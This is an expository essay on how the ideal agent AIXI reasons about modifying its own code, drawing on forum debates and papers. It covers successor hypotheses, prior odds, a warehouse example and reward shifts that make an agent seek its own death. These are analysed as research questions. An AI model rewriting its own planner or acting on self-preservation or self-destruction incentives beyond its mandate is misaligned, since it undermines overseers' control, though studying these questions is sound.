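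One commenter replied that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. Soares answered that an ideal agent should still be able to win, regardless of what humans can do. Another commenter suggested that Rob could compute at full power all the time and usually cooperate, so that Omega couldn't infer its choice from its temperature. Soares's Omega follows a fixed rule and defects against every hot robot, but the suggestion might work against an Omega that adapts.

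Soares used both games to challenge Hutter's claim that AIXItl is superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and length. Hutter's theorem covers only programs that affect the world solely through their actions, so the games don't refute it. They show that the theorem gives no guarantee for a machine whose registers or temperature affect what happens to it. They also reveal little about what AIXI can represent, because AIXItl could predict every move Omega makes and still lose. A commenter, Cyan, had previously disputed the claim that Solomonoff's predictor can't learn such facts. When Cyan raised the matter again, Soares replied that he wasn't making that claim in this post.

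### Connecting the agent's output to its program

The obvious way to let AIXItl change its own code is to connect its output to the registers that hold its program. Soares had considered this and objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl, because after the first rewrite the machine would run whatever code AIXItl wrote. The proofs about AIXItl assume that it keeps choosing the actions, so they would no longer apply. The new program might not even have a model of its environment. Soares allowed that some training procedure might make such a machine work, but he didn't know of one.

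One commenter argued that Soares was blaming AIXItl for a fault in how it was connected to the robot. AIXItl outputs a string of bits, and every robot that runs it needs a component to turn those bits into movements. AIXItl's definition doesn't specify this component, so an engineer has to design it. If the engineer left out "move right", any agent would lose the Precommitment game, however intelligent it was. A component that lets the bits rewrite registers is just another design, and the calculation that produces the bits is still AIXItl's.

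This answers the objection that AIXItl can't win because it can't reach its registers, but it doesn't restore Hutter's guarantees, because AIXItl would still calculate as if the new program's choices were its own. The commenter expected a robot wired this way to destroy itself by experimenting before it learned to win. Another commenter predicted the same for any agent without detailed advance knowledge of its environment, and noted that Soares's small program wins only because its author knew the rules.

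A third commenter proposed wiring that keeps AIXItl in charge. An outer program would repeat four steps:

1. Give AIXItl the current state of the machine as its percept.
2. Treat AIXItl's output as a new program.
3. Save a copy of the machine's state where the new program can't reach it.
4. Run the new program, then reload the saved copy.

The new program must be written in a language in which every program eventually stops, so AIXItl always regains control. This design looks sufficient for the Precommitment game if the language allows wait loops. Omega leaves every register after R7 free and lets R7 start any code after its wait, so AIXItl could write a temporary program that sets the eight registers, drops the cargo and then reloads the planner in time for step 4.

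The design works because, with the outer program in place, AIXItl's assumption about who chooses next is true. The commenter acknowledged that AIXItl would not control the saved copy, that something in the environment might damage the copy, and that a stricter Omega might restrict where the robot could keep it. The design also gives AIXItl no way to replace itself permanently.

### Hypotheses in which a successor takes control

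Cyan doubted that AIXI can't learn facts about its own hardware, because AIXI's mixture includes every computable environment. If people can learn that they are physical objects and AIXI can't, Cyan argued, then human learning must do something that no program can do. Bensinger replied that AIXI's hypotheses do include worlds with scientists who understand the machine that runs AIXI, but he thought they lack any way to identify that machine as the agent considering the hypotheses. In his terms, AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every "indexical" one, meaning a hypothesis about which part of the world the agent is.

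Another commenter, dankane, asked what difference this would make to AIXI's behaviour. Suppose AIXI notices that the outputs of a computer, which dankane called BRAIN, nearly always match its actions. AIXI could then adopt the hypothesis that its actions affect the world only through BRAIN. Bensinger answered that AIXI would still regard BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel, and would be less careful with it than with something it took to be itself. But as dankane replied, AIXI would predict that if BRAIN were destroyed, its actions would have no further effect on its percepts, which seems a good enough reason to be careful.

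Cyan tried to construct such a hypothesis in full detail. The program would simulate the physics of the whole machine, including its camera, its circuit board and a computable substitute for its planner, and would read AIXI's next percept off the simulated input wire. It would also receive AIXI's action as an input and set the voltage on the simulated output wire to match. This fails if, for example, a laser in the simulation cuts the machine in half. Under the simulated physics, no signal can then get from the input wire to the output wire, but the program still sets the output voltage to match whatever action AIXI chooses. Cyan took this to be the boundary Soares had been talking about and conceded the point.

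However, a program can stop using AIXI's actions. In a comment on Bensinger's post, a participant called V_V described hypotheses in which the environment uses AIXI's actions up to some step, after which a subroutine called "AGENT" inside the hypothesis supplies the actions instead.

V_V described this in words, but it is easy to write down. Let $w$ be a program that computes percepts from actions, let $S$ be the successor's code, and let $k$ be the last step at which AIXI has control. Write $\tilde a_t$ for the action that takes effect at step $t$. Then

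$$\tilde a_t=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{if } t\le k\\ S(\tilde a_{<t},e_{<t}) & \text{if } t>k\end{cases}\qquad\qquad e_t=w(\tilde a_{1:t})$$

If $w$ and $S$ are computable, the combined program is too, so it is one of the programs $q$ in AIXI's sum. The step $k$ can be the step at which AIXI outputs a command to overwrite its planner, rather than one fixed in advance, and $S$ can be whatever code the command contains.

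After step $k$, the percepts no longer depend on AIXI's actions. AIXI's equation still takes a max over those actions, but every option leads to the same percepts, so the max makes no difference. For any history $h$ after the handover,

$$V^*_q(h)=V^S_w(h)$$

The left side is the value AIXI computes if it is certain of this hypothesis. The right side is the expected reward when $S$ acts in the world $w$. In the earlier example of a successor that flips a coin, AIXI valued the last step at 1 instead of 1/2. Under a handover hypothesis that describes the coin flip, it computes the correct value of 1/2.

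V_V applied this to the anvil. Suppose AIXI is about to take the last action that will affect the environment, and AGENT will control the robot afterwards. Dropping the anvil now would damage AGENT, which would then collect less reward. Such a hypothesis gives AIXI a reason not to drop the anvil, even though it doesn't identify AGENT as AIXI.

AIXI would rarely be certain of such a hypothesis. If it gave 20% probability to the hypothesis that a coin-flipping successor takes over and 80% to the hypothesis that it keeps control itself, it would value the situation at $0.2\times\tfrac12+0.8\times1=0.9$, far above the true value of 1/2. V_V recognised that showing these hypotheses exist does not explain how AIXI could come to give them enough probability.

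### How closely a hypothesis can match the change

One critic in the discussion under Soares's post had claimed that every world in AIXI's hypothesis class has a boundary between agent and environment. After V_V's argument, the critic conceded that AIXI does consider worlds that stop responding to its output and respond to a computable approximation of AIXI instead, but thought it too generous to say that AIXI identifies itself with the approximation.

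In these hypotheses, the successor is an external approximation, a computable agent that behaves almost as AIXI does and that AIXI treats as part of its environment. It can't be AIXI itself, because AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class. V_V had already acknowledged this and said that AIXI would have to rely on a mixture of computable approximations. AIXItl has a similar difficulty, since no program within its time limit can run AIXItl.

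How much this limit matters depends on the change. If the new code is an ordinary computer program, AIXI's class contains a hypothesis in which exactly that program takes over. AIXI also doesn't need a model of itself when a fault only alters its commands after it issues them. The anonymous researcher's example was an environment in which, from step 718 onwards, one action has the effect of another. AIXI would record that it had moved its left arm but see the right arm move. A hypothesis can describe this exactly because it takes AIXI's action as an input and only has to swap it for another.

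The limit applies when AIXI's own calculation continues in an altered form. Suppose an error corrupts AIXI's record of its history and the planner then works from the false record. Its later actions will be those AIXI would choose given the false history, and in general no program can compute these choices for every history. A program can still list them for a limited number of steps, but even with only two possible percepts at each step, a full list for histories of 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ entries. Unless the list can be compressed, a program containing it would be extremely long, and AIXI's prior gives long programs very little weight.

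| Change to the machine | Closest hypothesis in AIXI's class |
|---|---|
| A fault swaps two of AIXI's commands | Exact: the program swaps the actions it receives |
| The machine stops for good | Equivalent for choosing actions: the percepts end, or show nothing and bring no reward |
| An ordinary program replaces the planner | Exact: the program runs the successor's code and ignores AIXI |
| An error corrupts AIXI's record and the planner keeps running | An approximation, or a list of AIXI's choices for a limited number of steps |
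| Another uncomputable agent replaces the planner | An approximation, or a similar list |

The last two cases could arise only on a machine that runs an uncomputable agent, which no physical computer can do. One commenter similarly objected to the claim that AIXI can't modify its own source code, on the grounds that no source code implements AIXI. A real machine would run a computable approximation, and any program that replaced it would also be computable. Ideal AIXI's class would therefore contain an exact description of the change, although the approximation's more limited class might not.

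Under every hypothesis in its class, AIXI's equation keeps choosing actions for AIXI, even after a successor has taken over and those actions no longer affect the modelled world. Bensinger is right that AIXI can't represent the successor as the thing it has become. But AIXI chooses its actions by the percepts it predicts, and a hypothesis in which a successor takes over can predict the successor's percepts without representing the successor as AIXI. In his reply to Cyan, Bensinger allowed that AIXI's class includes experts on AIXI that could advise it on how to behave as a physical object should, but he doubted that AIXI's prior would give those experts a reasonable probability.

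## Why accurate past predictions do not justify a self-modifying action

A hypothesis in which a successor takes control can influence AIXI's choice only if AIXI gives it enough probability before making the change. In the discussion under Soares's post, V_V explained how such hypotheses could gain probability. The critic who had conceded that AIXI's hypothesis class contains them replied that this explanation relies on observations AIXI doesn't have when it chooses.

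### The exchange under Soares's post

After the concession, the critic still saw no reason for AIXI to find such a hypothesis likely. The critic also doubted that AIXI could correctly understand a change to its own code by treating it as a change to an outside approximation of itself. AIXI does well in computable environments that it interacts with only through its inputs and outputs, but the critic did not think this was a reason to expect it to do well in an environment that merely resembles one of them.

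V_V's "simple answer" was that the successor hypotheses accurately predict what the agent observes after a self-modifying action, so they would then gain weight at the expense of hypotheses in which AIXI keeps control. V_V didn't think this made the problem easy, because an agent that experiments with its own code can accidentally do the equivalent of dropping an anvil on itself.

The critic pointed out that V_V's answer works only if the environment keeps sending AIXI the same signals as the successor after it stops responding to AIXI's output. On a real machine, this depends on what happens to the old planner. If the new code overwrites it, no planner is left to update. If the old planner keeps running on a spare processor, with its inputs connected and its outputs cut, it will soon become confident that a successor is in control, but it can't act on this. If the successor inherits the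 record, it can learn from what follows and use this to judge a later change, but the decision about the original change has already been made.

The critic's main objection was that even if the signals continued, AIXI would have no information about what it observes after modifying itself until it had done so. Another commenter made the same point in terms of probability, saying that successor hypotheses would help AIXI decide how to self-modify only if they dominated its predictions before it had observed any modification. The commenter thought this might be possible but didn't say how.

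The conversation between V_V and the critic ended with traps, situations from which no later action can recover the lost reward. The critic said that no agent can do best in every environment that contains traps, so the difficulty isn't specific to AIXI. V_V concluded that they didn't really disagree. They did agree about traps, but V_V never answered the point about missing data, which is a separate problem. An agent that has watched stones fall off a cliff has good evidence about the cliff, although stepping off it is a trap. The same agent may have no idea what happens when it flips a switch it has never touched, even if the switch is harmless and easy to flip back.

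### What a record without the action can settle

In the same discussion, Cyan had described how a complicated hypothesis can become likely after the simpler ones fail to predict the percepts and drop out. The critic objected that some of the hypotheses Cyan had in mind can't help AIXI choose an action, because if its actions never affect anything, they all have the same value. Cyan replied that the data would eliminate those hypotheses right away.

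Data can eliminate a hypothesis only through a percept that the hypothesis failed to predict. The first time a robot arm moves on AIXI's command, for example, that percept rules out the hypothesis that AIXI's commands have no effect. But every percept before AIXI overwrites its planner fits the hypothesis that its commands will have no effect afterward, whether or not that hypothesis is true.

To state this exactly, let $m$ be a self-modifying action that the agent has never taken, and let $h$ be its history so far. Take two hypotheses $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ with prior weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. AIXI's mixture, in the form that Leike and Hutter use, is the weighted sum $\xi=\sum_i w_i\nu_i$. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a hypothesis after the history $h$ is

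$$w_i(h)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when one weight is divided by another. The remaining probabilities split into one factor per step:

$$\frac{w_1(h)}{w_2(h)}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}\;\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\frac{\nu_1(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\nu_2(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)}$$

Suppose that the two hypotheses give the same probabilities after every history and action that don't include $m$. Each fraction in the product is then 1, and

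$$\frac{w_1(h)}{w_2(h)}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

The result doesn't depend on the length of the history, so at the moment of choice the agent has the same odds it started with, as it did with the red button.

We can construct such a pair from any program $q$ that fits the record by adding an instruction to print different percepts once $m$ occurs. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the altered program has 1/1,024 of the original's weight, both before the first percept and after the billionth. The altered program may still be the one that correctly predicts what follows $m$. Whether shorter programs tend to be right about code changes is a separate question about the prior.

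A hypothesis's share of the total probability can still change a great deal. Suppose three hypotheses that agree on everything except $m$ start with a combined share of 0.1%, and the data eventually eliminate all the others. Their combined share rises to 100%, and each one's share grows a thousandfold. V_V is right that hypotheses gain weight by predicting well, but an accurate record increases the share of every hypothesis that fits it by the same factor, including those that are wrong about $m$.

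The value of $m$ follows from these weights. Once the surviving hypotheses agree about everything except $m$, the expected reward from taking $m$ and then following a fixed policy $\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi}(hm)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,V_i^{\pi}(hm)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $V_i^{\pi}$ is the expected reward if hypothesis $i$ is true and the sums cover the survivors. The weights in this average are prior weights. The record determines which hypotheses are in the sum and what situation the agent is in when it takes $m$, but it has no influence on how much each survivor counts relative to the others.

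Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. Leike and Hutter note that when a program generates the sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most a multiple of that program's length in wrong predictions. If two hypotheses disagree about the next bit, seeing that bit tests both. A false hypothesis that always predicts correctly does no harm. AIXI, however, may have to choose between actions when its remaining hypotheses disagree about the results, and it sees the result only of the action it takes. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely, because acting on a Bayesian prior doesn't lead to enough exploration.

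The convergence theorem for AIXI's predictions does not justify taking a self-modifying action $m$, because the theorem is on-policy and has no term for $m$ until the agent takes it. Even then, the finite bound on total squared error allows a bad mistake about the percept that follows $m$. The agent cannot recover from that mistake if $m$ destroys the machine.

The cancellation depends on AIXI's hypotheses assigning no probabilities to its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses one distribution to predict both actions and percepts. Its hypotheses gain or lose weight with each action as well as each percept, so the odds between two hypotheses can change even if they agree about every percept in the record.

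Suppose one hypothesis assigns a 1% probability to the agent taking $m$ at each step, and another assigns 0.01%. Then 1,000 steps without $m$ shift the odds towards the second hypothesis by a factor of about 21,000. When the agent evaluates $m$, it also conditions on taking $m$, which shifts the odds back by a factor of 100. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. Both shifts reflect how well each hypothesis predicts the agent's choices, so they give information about the consequences of $m$ only if the prior connects those consequences with how the agent chooses.

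### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose that AIXI controls a warehouse robot and receives rewards for sorting parcels. The command $m$ writes a new sorting program over the file that holds the planner. A lock prevents AIXI from using $m$ for the first million steps. When the lock opens, AIXI expects a total future reward of 50 if it leaves its code alone. Three hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

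| Hypothesis | What happens after $m$ | Total future reward |
|---|---|---|
| "I stay in control" | The arm becomes faster and AIXI continues to choose its movements | 90 |
| "A successor works" | The new program takes over and sorts parcels by itself | 70 |
| "The machine fails" | The new program crashes and the robot stops for good | 0 |

The hypothesis "I stay in control" best matches the assumption in AIXI's equation that AIXI chooses every later action. The other two hypotheses are handover hypotheses of V_V's kind, because a crashed program is also a successor, even though it does nothing useful.

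Now consider two agents with different priors. The odds below are in the order of the table above.

| Prior odds | Probabilities | Expected value of $m$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 : 1 : 2 | 73%, 9%, 18% | 790/11, about 71.8 | Takes $m$ |
| 2 : 1 : 8 | 18%, 9%, 73% | 250/11, about 22.7 | Keeps its code |

In the first row, for instance, the calculation is $(8\times90+1\times70+2\times0)/11$. (AIXI chooses its later actions to maximise the average over all hypotheses, and in general this gives less than the average of the best result under each one. Here the two are equal, because later actions make a difference only under "I stay in control".)

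The million steps before the lock opens change neither figure. Suppose all three hypotheses gave each percept a probability of 90% when it arrived. The weight of each hypothesis, before rescaling, then falls to about $10^{-45{,}758}$ times its original size. Because this factor is the same for all three, the odds are still 8 : 1 : 2 for one agent and 2 : 1 : 8 for the other.

The two agents' records contain the same actions, percepts and predictions at every step, so the agents have been equally accurate. Yet one overwrites its planner as soon as it can, and the other refuses. If an engineer trusted the first agent's judgement about $m$ because of its excellent record, the second agent's record would be an equally good reason to trust the opposite judgement.

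Which agent does better depends on which hypothesis is true. If the machine fails, the first agent loses the 50 points it would have earned. If a successor works, the second agent misses a gain of 20 points. In that case, the first agent chooses correctly, but mostly for the wrong reason, since about 65 of the 71.8 points in its estimate come from the false hypothesis that it will stay in control.

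The example also shows that successor hypotheses don't need to dominate AIXI's predictions in order to affect its choice, as the commenter had suggested. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of the three hypotheses. Taking $m$ is better than keeping the code when

$$40\,p_1+20\,p_2>50\,p_3$$

If the first two hypotheses have odds of 8 to 1, a 44% probability of failure is enough to make AIXI keep its code, even though "I stay in control" is still the most likely of the three hypotheses. The commenter's point about timing still holds, because AIXI would have to assign that 44% before it had seen any planner of its own replaced.

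The odds would have changed quickly if the hypotheses had assigned different probabilities to anything in the record. Suppose the defect behind "the machine fails" would also make the processor run slightly warm, so that this hypothesis assigned a probability of 80% to each of a hundred recorded temperature readings, while the others assigned 90%. Its odds relative to each of the others would fall by a factor of about 130,000. The second agent would then value $m$ at 83.3 and take it, without having seen what $m$ does.

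### Whether ordinary induction has the same gap

One objection is that every prediction goes beyond the data. Nobody has dropped this particular cup from this particular roof, but people know roughly what would happen. A chess program has no record of most of the positions it reaches. If a lack of direct observations left AIXI with only its prior, it could never justify any new action, and self-modification would be no different from other new actions.

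A hypothesis makes predictions for every action, and it may use the same law to predict the result of an untried action and the percepts the agent has already received. Observations of other falling objects support the hypotheses in which the cup falls, because those hypotheses apply the same law of gravity to both. In the derivation above, the odds between two hypotheses stay fixed only when they agree on everything the agent has seen. If a shared law connects past observations with $m$, hypotheses that differ about $m$ also differ about those observations, and the odds can change.

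Time passing can also provide evidence. Consider a family of hypotheses in which AIXI loses control at some step $k$ whatever it does, and give the hypothesis for step $k$ a weight proportional to $1/(k(k+1))$. Each step at which AIXI observes that it is still in control eliminates one of them. After a million steps, the family's total weight has fallen to about a millionth of what it was. This is why we normally expect tomorrow to be like today. Hypotheses in which AIXI loses control when it takes the self-modifying action $m$ lose no weight over the same period, because AIXI has never taken $m$.

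AIXI could also get evidence about $m$ itself from other machines. Suppose AIXI sees another robot of the same model in the warehouse receive the new program and go on sorting parcels. This had a probability of 90% under both "I stay in control" and "a successor works", because they differ only about what happens to AIXI's own machine. The effect on the failure hypothesis depends on why the machine would fail.

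Start with odds of 2 : 1 : 8, and suppose first that the whole weight of 8 belongs to "the program crashes robots of this model", which gave the other robot only a 10% chance of survival. Alternatively, suppose that this general hypothesis has a weight of 5 and that the other 3 belong to "the program crashes only AIXI's robot", which gave the other robot a 90% chance. The value of $m$ then changes as follows:

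| Other robots seen to survive | All 8 on the general hypothesis | 5 on the general hypothesis, 3 on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 64.3 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 41.2 |
| Very many | 83.3 | 41.7 |

In the middle column, a single observation is enough to make AIXI take $m$. In the right-hand column, AIXI keeps its code however many robots it sees survive. The observations eliminate the general hypothesis, but they don't count against the hypothesis that makes an exception of AIXI's own machine, because it predicted every one of them. So the objection is correct that indirect evidence can change the odds, sometimes by a lot, but how much depends on the weight the prior gives to hypotheses that make such an exception.

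"I stay in control" is an exception of this sort. Under this hypothesis, the other robots are ordinary machines whose behaviour depends on their programs, but AIXI's robot goes on obeying AIXI after its program has changed. In both columns it remains twice as likely as "a successor works", no matter how many robots AIXI watches. If a successor would take over and earn 70, the estimate in the middle column still approaches 83.3. This overestimate is harmless when keeping the code is worth 50, but if keeping it were worth 75, AIXI would replace its planner with a successor that earns less.

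Bensinger's comparison with hallucinogens has the same structure. No observation of other people could refute the idea that one's own brain alone is immune to them, but people don't take that idea seriously.

In V_V's hypotheses, AIXI lacks evidence about the rule for when the successor takes over. Every step in AIXI's record tests the program $w$, which computes percepts from actions, because AIXI's own actions have been the input to $w$. If AIXI knows the code $S$ that it is about to install, and $S$ is an ordinary computer program, it can work out what $S$ would do in any situation without observing it. But the takeover rule has never been triggered, since AIXI's own actions have taken effect at every step so far. Everitt and colleagues build this rule into their agent, whereas AIXI would have to infer it.

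Knowledge of physics and hardware could help with that inference. Cyan imagined an AIXI that already understands physics and has a mirror nearby. Such an agent could learn that its camera and motors obey the same laws as everything else. An anonymous researcher whose comments Bensinger collected similarly expected that an AIXI with a body would observe parts of that body and form a model good enough to speculate about self-modification.

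That seems plausible, and it would make the hypothesis "a successor works" well supported in most respects. With a detailed model of its circuit board, AIXI could predict which memory cells $m$ would overwrite and what voltages would reach the arm if the board followed the usual laws. But a rival hypothesis can include the same board and laws, except that the voltage on the output wire always matches AIXI's chosen action. The two hypotheses agree as long as the original planner works, because the physical calculation and AIXI's choice then give the same voltage. Their predictions differ only when the planner stops working or changes. Cyan's laser example contained a version of this exception.

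Accidental damage might test the exception. In his argument with Cyan, Soares claimed that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from altering its code, because it assumes it will keep acting like AIXItl. He anticipated the reply that AIXItl would learn to prevent such errors if they all happened to lower its reward, but dismissed it because in some situations they wouldn't.

Errors that the machine survives do leave traces in the record, though. Suppose that a monitor reports ten altered bits in the planner's memory and the machine is still running. Under a hypothesis in which each altered bit has a 50% chance of stopping the machine, this outcome had a probability of 1/1,024, so the odds of that hypothesis relative to one in which altered bits are harmless fall by a factor of 1,024. AIXI now has real data about changes to its own code, but they are evidence about $m$ only under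 hypotheses that connect altering a single bit with replacing the whole program, and that connection is weak. A planner may well keep working with ten wrong bits among billions and still stop working when another program replaces it.

### A prediction without evidence to support it

AIXI still makes predictions about a self-modifying action. For any finite sequence of actions and percepts, some program in its class outputs those percepts in response to those actions. The universal prior therefore gives every possible percept after $m$ a positive probability, and AIXI can always calculate an expected reward. With odds of 2 : 1 : 8, it assigns a 73% probability to the machine's failure and a value of 22.7 to $m$. The critic's claim that AIXI has no information about what it will observe after the change is defensible if it means that nothing in the record separates the competing predictions,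 but false if it means that AIXI makes no prediction.

The distinction is easy to miss because a probability doesn't show how many observations it is based on. If every possible bias of a coin is initially treated as equally likely, the probability of heads is 1/2 before any toss and also 1/2 after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads. The difference appears only with further tosses. A head on the next toss raises the probability to 2/3 in the first case and to about 0.5005 in the second.

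When AIXI evaluates ordinary actions, its equation accounts for this difference by calculating how each possible percept would change its later choices. An uncertain action can therefore be worth trying for what the agent would learn from it. In the warehouse example, $m$ has no such benefit. If a successor takes over or the machine fails, AIXI's later choices have no effect, so nothing it might learn from $m$ could improve them. If AIXI stays in control, its best plan for sorting parcels is already included in the 90. AIXI therefore treats a 73% chance of failure that comes entirely from its prior the same as one based on thousands of observed replacements.

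## What the prior decides when there are no data

The odds of 2 : 1 : 8 in the warehouse example were invented. In AIXI's own prior, the odds between hypotheses that fit the record equally well depend on the lengths of their programs. Bensinger thought these lengths would mislead AIXI about changes to its own code, so its mistakes would come partly from its prior and not only from having seen too little. Cyan asked him why he was so sure that AIXI's wrong view of itself would have a shorter program than the right one.

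### Whether predicting an end takes more bits

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes letting hypotheses print a third symbol, 2, that stands for death. AIXI's designers could then delete every program that prints a 0 or 1 after a 2. Bensinger replies that AIXI would still never strongly expect a 2 after seeing only 0s and 1s. He argues that for any program that prints the record so far and then 2 forever, a shorter program prints the same record and continues with 0s and 1s. He makes the same argument about programs that halt or predict some other radical change in experience.

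Whether Bensinger is right depends on how the program produces the ending. If the program consists of a rule that fits the record and a separate instruction to stop after the self-modifying action $m$, his argument works, because deleting the instruction leaves a shorter program that fits the record equally well. His claim that the ability to halt is itself a complication is less convincing, because AIXI runs every hypothesis on the same universal machine and a program's length includes only its own instructions.

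An ending can also follow from the rule itself. In Xia's example, AIXI sees the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and should consider 2 followed by endless zeros a likely continuation. In a programming language whose subtraction never goes below zero, the program "start at 12 and keep subtracting 2" produces this continuation without an instruction about when to stop. In a language with negative numbers, the same program continues to −2 and −4, and a program that stays at zero needs an extra instruction.

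Bensinger answers that a robot's record will look nothing like a countdown by the time it reaches a cliff. Its 0s have always eventually given way to a 1, and its punishments have always ended, so the shortest program that fits this record is very unlikely to predict zeros forever after the jump. He compares AIXI to someone who, after a series of bizarre accidents while making toast, wonders whether the next attempt will end the universe. The comparison works if AIXI's best program is a list of patterns in its percepts, since someone who has only counted past burns has no reason to expect the toaster to fail permanently. It works less well if the program simulates the kitchen, because someone with the toaster's wiring diagram might be able to calculate that it will.

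### Whether the agent's hardware needs a special rule

Cyan expected the ordinary physical prediction to have the shorter program. A program that correctly describes how the world works applies the same laws everywhere. To predict that AIXI's experience continues normally after AIXI smashes its own computer, the program must exempt that computer from the laws, and specifying which part of the universe to exempt takes extra bits.

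Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every hypothesis AIXI gives weight to must single out that part of the universe anyway, because it correlates with AIXI's inputs and actions. A program that simulates a world must also specify where to read AIXI's percepts and where its actions enter. Cyan answered that AIXI can learn that the part is special in this sense, which is consistent with physics, whereas the claim that it is exempt from physics is false.

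But a prior can't assign a program less weight for being false, so Cyan's argument requires the exemption to add bits to the program. We can check whether it does in Cyan's simulation of the whole machine, where the program puts AIXI's chosen action on a simulated output wire.

| Prediction | What the program needs in addition |
|---|---|
| After the camera breaks, the picture goes dark | Nothing, because the simulated camera stops sending a signal |
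| After the camera breaks, the picture continues | An instruction that supplies a picture from somewhere else |
| After new code replaces the planner, AIXI still moves the arm | Nothing, because the program keeps putting AIXI's actions on the wire |
| After new code replaces the planner, the new code moves the arm | An instruction to stop putting AIXI's actions on the wire |

A program needs the extra instruction to make the false prediction about the camera, as Cyan expected. The anvil case is similar, because a smashed camera sends no picture and a voltage on a severed wire doesn't move the arm. The shortest of these programs therefore already predicts that the anvil will leave AIXI unable to see or act.

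For the planner, the true prediction needs the extra instruction. Here itaibn0's reply is decisive, because the program must put AIXI's actions on the output wire to fit the record, which already exempts the planner from physics. A successor hypothesis must add a condition that ends the exemption. If that takes 30 bits, "I stay in control" has about a billion times the weight of "a successor works" when AIXI considers $m$. So if AIXI's best hypotheses are simulations of this type, Bensinger's suspicion of the prior looks justified for a change of code, but not for an anvil.

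A program could avoid the exemption by ignoring AIXI's actions and letting the simulated planner determine the signal on the wire. If the simulated planner makes the same choices as the real one, this program fits the past observations and also predicts what happens when new code replaces the planner. *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that a physical approximation of AIXI is likely to develop a reductionist model of the world, doubt that its decisions have any effect and start to behave erratically. A program that ignores AIXI's actions would lead to this result, because it could describe a code change perfectly and still give AIXI no reason to make or avoid one.

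### The cost of simulating AIXI

If the real planner is ideal AIXI, no program can reproduce its choices in general. The critic who debated V_V in 2014 pointed out that a hypothesis with a simulated planner would therefore have to use an approximation. The critic added that this approximation would need to become more accurate, and so longer, as the record grew. A hypothesis in which AIXI hands control to such an approximation would be longer still, because it must also specify when the handover happens. The critic doubted that either hypothesis could become AIXI's leading one.

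Suppose that AIXI chooses between two actions at each step and that an approximation gets 99% of the choices right. To keep the simulated world consistent with the record, the program must also list the steps where the approximation is wrong. A list of 10 errors in 1,000 steps takes about 78 bits, and a list of 100 errors in 10,000 steps takes about 800. The program would need far fewer extra bits if AIXI had settled into a routine, because it only has to match the choices AIXI has made, and a very short program can match a million presses of the same button.

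Cyan replied that a leading hypothesis has to be consistent with the data, and that any hypothesis that accounts for an AIXI in the world must contain at least an approximation of AIXI. This reply would work if the data eventually refuted every shorter hypothesis. But the program that takes AIXI's actions as inputs doesn't need to approximate AIXI, and no percept before the code change is evidence against it.

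V_V's handover hypotheses also use AIXI's real actions until the handover, so they don't need to get longer as the record does. They need to approximate only what comes afterwards, and only if the successor is itself too complex for any program to reproduce. When AIXI makes its choice, no percepts have tested this approximation. If one approximation is 20 bits longer than a cruder one, it has about a millionth of the weight, and its greater accuracy has not yet raised that weight. AIXI would therefore mostly expect a crude version of such a successor.

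In either case, the program is longer because it must specify when the handover happens. A step number of about a million takes 20 bits, and somewhat more if the program must also mark where the number ends. A handover that depends on the command $m$ takes the same number of bits to specify whether AIXI first gives the command at step ten or step one billion.

### Missing probability as the chance of death

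Hypotheses can also predict that the percepts will end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability in AIXI's semimeasure $\xi$ as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying after history $h$ and action $a$:

$$L_\xi(ha)=1-\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)$$

If the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 0.7, the agent assigns a 30% probability to dying. Death here means that no percept arrives and the agent takes no further actions, since a policy gives actions only for histories that end in a percept. Leike and Hutter mentioned this interpretation in 2015 but regarded semimeasures as mainly a technical device. Martin and colleagues show that the shortfall affects behaviour. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death has the same value as staying forever in a state with a reward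 of 0.

The reward for death stays at 0 when a designer changes the other rewards. If those rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action offers some reward. If the designer subtracts 1 from all the other rewards, death becomes the best possible outcome and the same agent seeks it. When the probabilities add up to one, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't affect the agent's choices, because every plan loses the same amount. Here the subtraction doesn't apply to death, so plans that lead to death lose less than plans that avoid it.

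This can reverse a decision about self-modification. In the warehouse example, suppose that 100 steps remain, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and that "the machine fails" means the percepts end. The cautious agent, with odds of 2 : 1 : 8, then evaluates its options as follows:

| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the code | 50 | −50 |
| $m$, if AIXI stays in control | 90 | −10 |
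| $m$, if a successor works | 70 | −30 |
| $m$, if the machine fails | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of $m$ | 22.7 | −4.5 |
| Choice | Keeps its code | Takes $m$ |

The agent has the same beliefs in both columns. With negative rewards, it takes $m$ mainly because it thinks $m$ will probably kill it. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes sufficiently capable instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

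For any risky environment, AIXI's class of hypotheses normally contains a safe version, which rescales the percept probabilities so that they add up to one. Each time the agent survives a risk, the odds shift towards the safe version. Only the agent's death could shift them back, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent at each step, and the agent initially considers this environment and one with no risk of death equally likely. It starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of dying at the next step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the risky environment falls to 11% and its estimate of the chance of dying falls to 1.1%, although the true risk is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of this chance tends to zero for the actions it takes, even if the environment remains dangerous.

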